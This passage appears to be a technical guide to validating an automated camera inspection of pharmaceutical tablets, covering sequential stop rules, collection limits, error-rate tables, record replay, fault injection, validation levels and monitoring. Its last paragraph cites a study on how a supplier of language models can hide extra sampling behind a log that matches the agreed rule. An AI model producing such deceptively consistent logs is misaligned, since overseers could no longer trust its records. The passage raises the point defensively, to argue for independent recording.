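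*A New Sampling Method Base on Sequential Tests* (Huang, 2024) is a less useful model. Huang ran 10,000 simulated inspections at a single defect rate and compared only the number of items inspected. The written rule also omits what happens to the batch when the inspector stops at the maximum sample size.

For a test with a collection limit, exact calculation is possible too. *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems* (2022) gives formulas that work backwards from the last permitted reading. An exact calculation for the tablet rule, with a perfect camera and no waiting tablets, gives these results:

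| True defect rate | Accepted | Rejected | Handed over at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 2% | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| 2.5% | 34% | 49% | 17% |
| 3% | 18% | 69% | 13% |
| 5% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The plant should first run its real software on simulated perfect photographs and compare the outcomes with these figures. A clear difference would mean a programming error. With 10,000 simulated bad batches, the share accepted should be between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent. With only 1,000, it could easily be from 0.4 to 1.6 percent, which is too wide a range to reveal a small error.

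The next simulations should include what the exact calculation leaves out, such as camera errors, slow reviewers and clustered defects. For example, if the camera misses half of all defects, a batch with 5 percent defects looks like one with 2.5 percent, and the system accepts 34 percent of such batches instead of 1 percent.

### How the collection limit changes the errors

ISO warns that adding an upper limit to a sequential plan designed without one usually distorts its error rates. By contrast, *Fading Boundaries* (2020) states that Wald's ordinary boundaries can stay virtually unchanged unless the limit is very tight. For the tablets, the result depends on where the limit is and what the plant does with undecided batches:

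| Limit | Good batches undecided | Bad batches undecided | Good batches rejected if the plant rejects all undecided ones | Bad batches accepted if the plant accepts all undecided ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 8% | 27% | 8.4% |
| 300 | 9% | 2% | 11% | 3.1% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 1.0% |

At 400 tablets, the plant could reject every undecided batch and still stay within its 5 percent limit on wrong rejections. At 200, it would reject more than a quarter of its good batches. Accepting undecided batches instead would break the 1 percent limit on wrong acceptances in every row that has a collection limit.

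A compromise is to choose whichever hypothesis is ahead at the limit. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) uses this rule and recalculates both error rates to allow for it. In the tablet plant, the system would accept an undecided batch if its score was above zero. With a limit of 400, it would accept 1.1 percent of bad batches and reject 3.1 percent of good ones. With a limit of 200, these error rates would be 2.7 and 6.0 percent, both above their targets.

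Lewis tested a method for choosing the limit from a paper by Jurgen Petersen. Sampling stops at the first point where the test would have accepted the required share of good lots, and the inspector rejects any lot that is still undecided. In the simulations, the chances of acceptance were statistically indistinguishable from those without a limit. Accepting some of the undecided lots raised the risk of accepting a bad lot from 10 percent to around 11 percent in the mildest version. Stopping earlier could keep one error rate at its target, but usually more than doubled the other.

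Lewis gives a limit of 215 items for defect rates of 1 and 5 percent, but this allows a 10 percent risk of accepting a bad lot, which is too high for the tablet plant. With a 1 percent risk, the same method gives a limit of 391 tablets. This is slightly better than a limit of 400 because no batch can pass between the 392nd and 430th tablets.

Handing undecided batches to a person, as in the specification, avoids these extra automatic errors at any limit.

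### Replaying old batches

Simulated batches may differ from real ones, so the plant will also want to run the new rule on its records. This works only if the records contain the readings that the new rule would have requested. For example, if the old system stopped after 111 tablets and the new rule would have tested more, the plant has no readings for the extra tablets.

*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) relies on two conditions for a replay of this kind. The old system must sometimes have taken each combination of readings that the new one would take. Whether it took a reading must also have depended only on information that is always in the records. The second condition fails if an inspector ordered laboratory tests because a batch "looked wrong" and never wrote down why.

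Even when both conditions hold, a rarely used test can look less useful than it is. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of spinal fluid samples in a study of Alzheimer's disease, which doctors took mainly from high-risk patients. With so few samples, the model's interpretation of them is uncertain. A simple measure of the model's remaining uncertainty combines the uncertainty caused by this lack of past data with the uncertainty that the test itself leaves. They separate the two and judge a test only by the second.

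Skipping the missing readings does not solve the problem either. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023) criticises earlier studies that biased their results by blocking requests for readings absent from the records without correcting for the blocking.

More records of the same kind may not help. Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, proves that even unlimited data from one measurement scheme can leave the value of another undetermined. In one example, a quantity changes over four points in time and the aim is to predict its average. The old scheme measures only the first point, and the new one would measure the second and third. Zhang constructs two versions of the process that produce identical data under the old scheme. The new scheme would explain 68 percent of the variation in the average in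 one version and 83 percent in the other.

Targeted extra measurements can settle such a question, and so can very detailed measurements of a smaller set of cases. The tablet plant could examine 400 tablets from each of 100 batches, whatever the score, and photograph every tablet four times in both kinds of light. It could then replay, on these data, any rule that stays within those limits.

### Faults and a fresh test

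Neither simulation nor replay shows whether the halts work in the factory. For that, the plant has to cause faults on purpose and write down the correct response beforehand:

| Introduced fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A tablet of another product | The system sets it aside or holds the batch |
| A speck on the lens | The system halts at the second marked tablet |
| A lamp dimmed in small steps | The system halts before it misses too many known defects |
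| The same image file sent four times | The software counts it as one photograph |
| A power cut just after a rejection | The rejection is still there after the restart |
| A reviewer who does not answer | The batch stays on hold and a deputy gets the alert |

The dimmed lamp needs particular care because poor light can hide real defects, and the score then rises smoothly to 4.55 with no visible sign of a problem. Dust instead creates false defects, which quickly become obvious.

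After the last change, the plant freezes the whole policy and tests it on new material. PIC/S's draft Annex 22 calls for an approved test plan before the test, with the measures, the acceptance criteria and a script of every step. The criteria should require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The plant therefore has to measure its current inspectors' performance, which it may never have done. Experts should verify the labels, and the plant should investigate and justify any failure to meet a criterion or to use all the test data.

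Testing whole batches is a poor way to confirm the error rates. The plant could make bad batches by mixing in 5 percent defective tablets, but if the system wrongly accepted none of 150 such batches, that would show only that its rate of wrong acceptance is below 2 percent. A system that works exactly as designed would have about a 77 percent chance of accepting at least one of the 150.

The plant can test more efficiently by running the camera on single tablets and calculating the batch score. If the camera misses at most 38 of 500 defective tablets, its miss rate is below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the plant can use that rate in the calculation. It should still run the complete system beside the existing inspection for a few dozen batches, because drawing tablets at random and sending cases to reviewers can go wrong in ways that neither the calculation nor the single-tablet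 test would reveal.

### Validation levels

The maturity model for AI in medicine manufacturing sorts systems into six validation levels. Erdmann and colleagues list minimum requirements for each, and levels III to V add to those before them:

| Level | System | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Runs in parallel and decides nothing | No validation |
| II | Fixed algorithms without machine learning | Ordinary software validation |
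| III | Trained model, locked between manual updates | Reasons for choosing the model, checks of training data and model quality, input monitoring, retraining procedures |
| IV | Triggers its own learning, while people control operation and updates | Monitoring of model quality, performance indicators with notifications, validation of human factors |
| V | Triggers its own learning, while people control updates but check operation only overall or by sample | Periodic retests with a defined data set, assurance of self-control, checks on a risk-based sample of outcomes |
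| VI | Learns autonomously | None available in 2022 |

The tablet system does not fit this scheme well because it decides by itself when to stop, but its model is locked. In the article's example, a locked model stays at level III even after people stop checking every decision, although the company may add sample checks. Level III does not require the plant to test a stop rule, so the plant should also adopt the three level V requirements, which address the risks of a system that controls itself.

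For the periodic retest, the plant could run the same set of known tablets through the camera every month and after every repair, keeping that set away from the developers. Repeating the introduced faults would provide the assurance of self-control. For the sampled checks, people would inspect tablets that the system had counted as sound, taking extra samples from new products, night shifts and batches that barely passed.

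### What to record and watch

The log should contain every photograph, score, discarded reading, halt, restart and reviewer's verdict, along with the model version and the limits in force. The number of tablets examined per batch is especially informative because, under the rule, about 33 percent of good batches should end at the 111th tablet, 25 percent at the 151st and 16 percent at the 191st.

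If the share ending at the 111th tablet rises to 57 percent, the product may have improved, or the camera may have begun to miss half of all defects, which would make a batch with 1 percent defects look like one with 0.5 percent. So a fall in the number of rounds can be as much of a warning as a rise. More photographs per tablet usually point to dirt, poor light or a change in the product.

The handover rate should be about 2 percent for good batches, plus those with a critical defect. A rise may mean that the camera is raising more false alarms or that the product has moved into the grey zone. The daily test tablets help to distinguish the two if the set includes both sound and defective tablets.

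Errors among accepted tablets are the most direct evidence of a problem, but they are slow to appear. Suppose 1 percent of tablets are defective, the camera normally misses 10 percent of those, and people check 500 randomly chosen accepted tablets a week. They will find an error about every two weeks. If the camera starts to miss half of all defects, they will find two or three a week, but they could need several weeks to recognise this as a real change. The 20 daily test tablets reveal the fault much faster. If 7 misses trigger an alarm, the plant would detect the fault on the first day with 94 percent probability and have a false alarm only about once in 400 days. It still needs the random checks because the test tablets contain only the kinds of defect that somebody thought to include.

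Monitoring should also cover the people who decide what happens to the waiting tablets. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the European draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process.

A log that matches the stop rule does not prove that the system followed it. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, studied suppliers of language models who charge for each sampled answer, and showed that a supplier can hide extra sampling while producing a log that matches the agreed rule at every step. Comparing logs across many cases makes extra sampling harder to conceal, and technical proof that the agreed program ran can also help. If the tablet plant buys its inspection software from a supplier, it should record each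 photograph itself, directly from the camera, before the supplier's software processes it.
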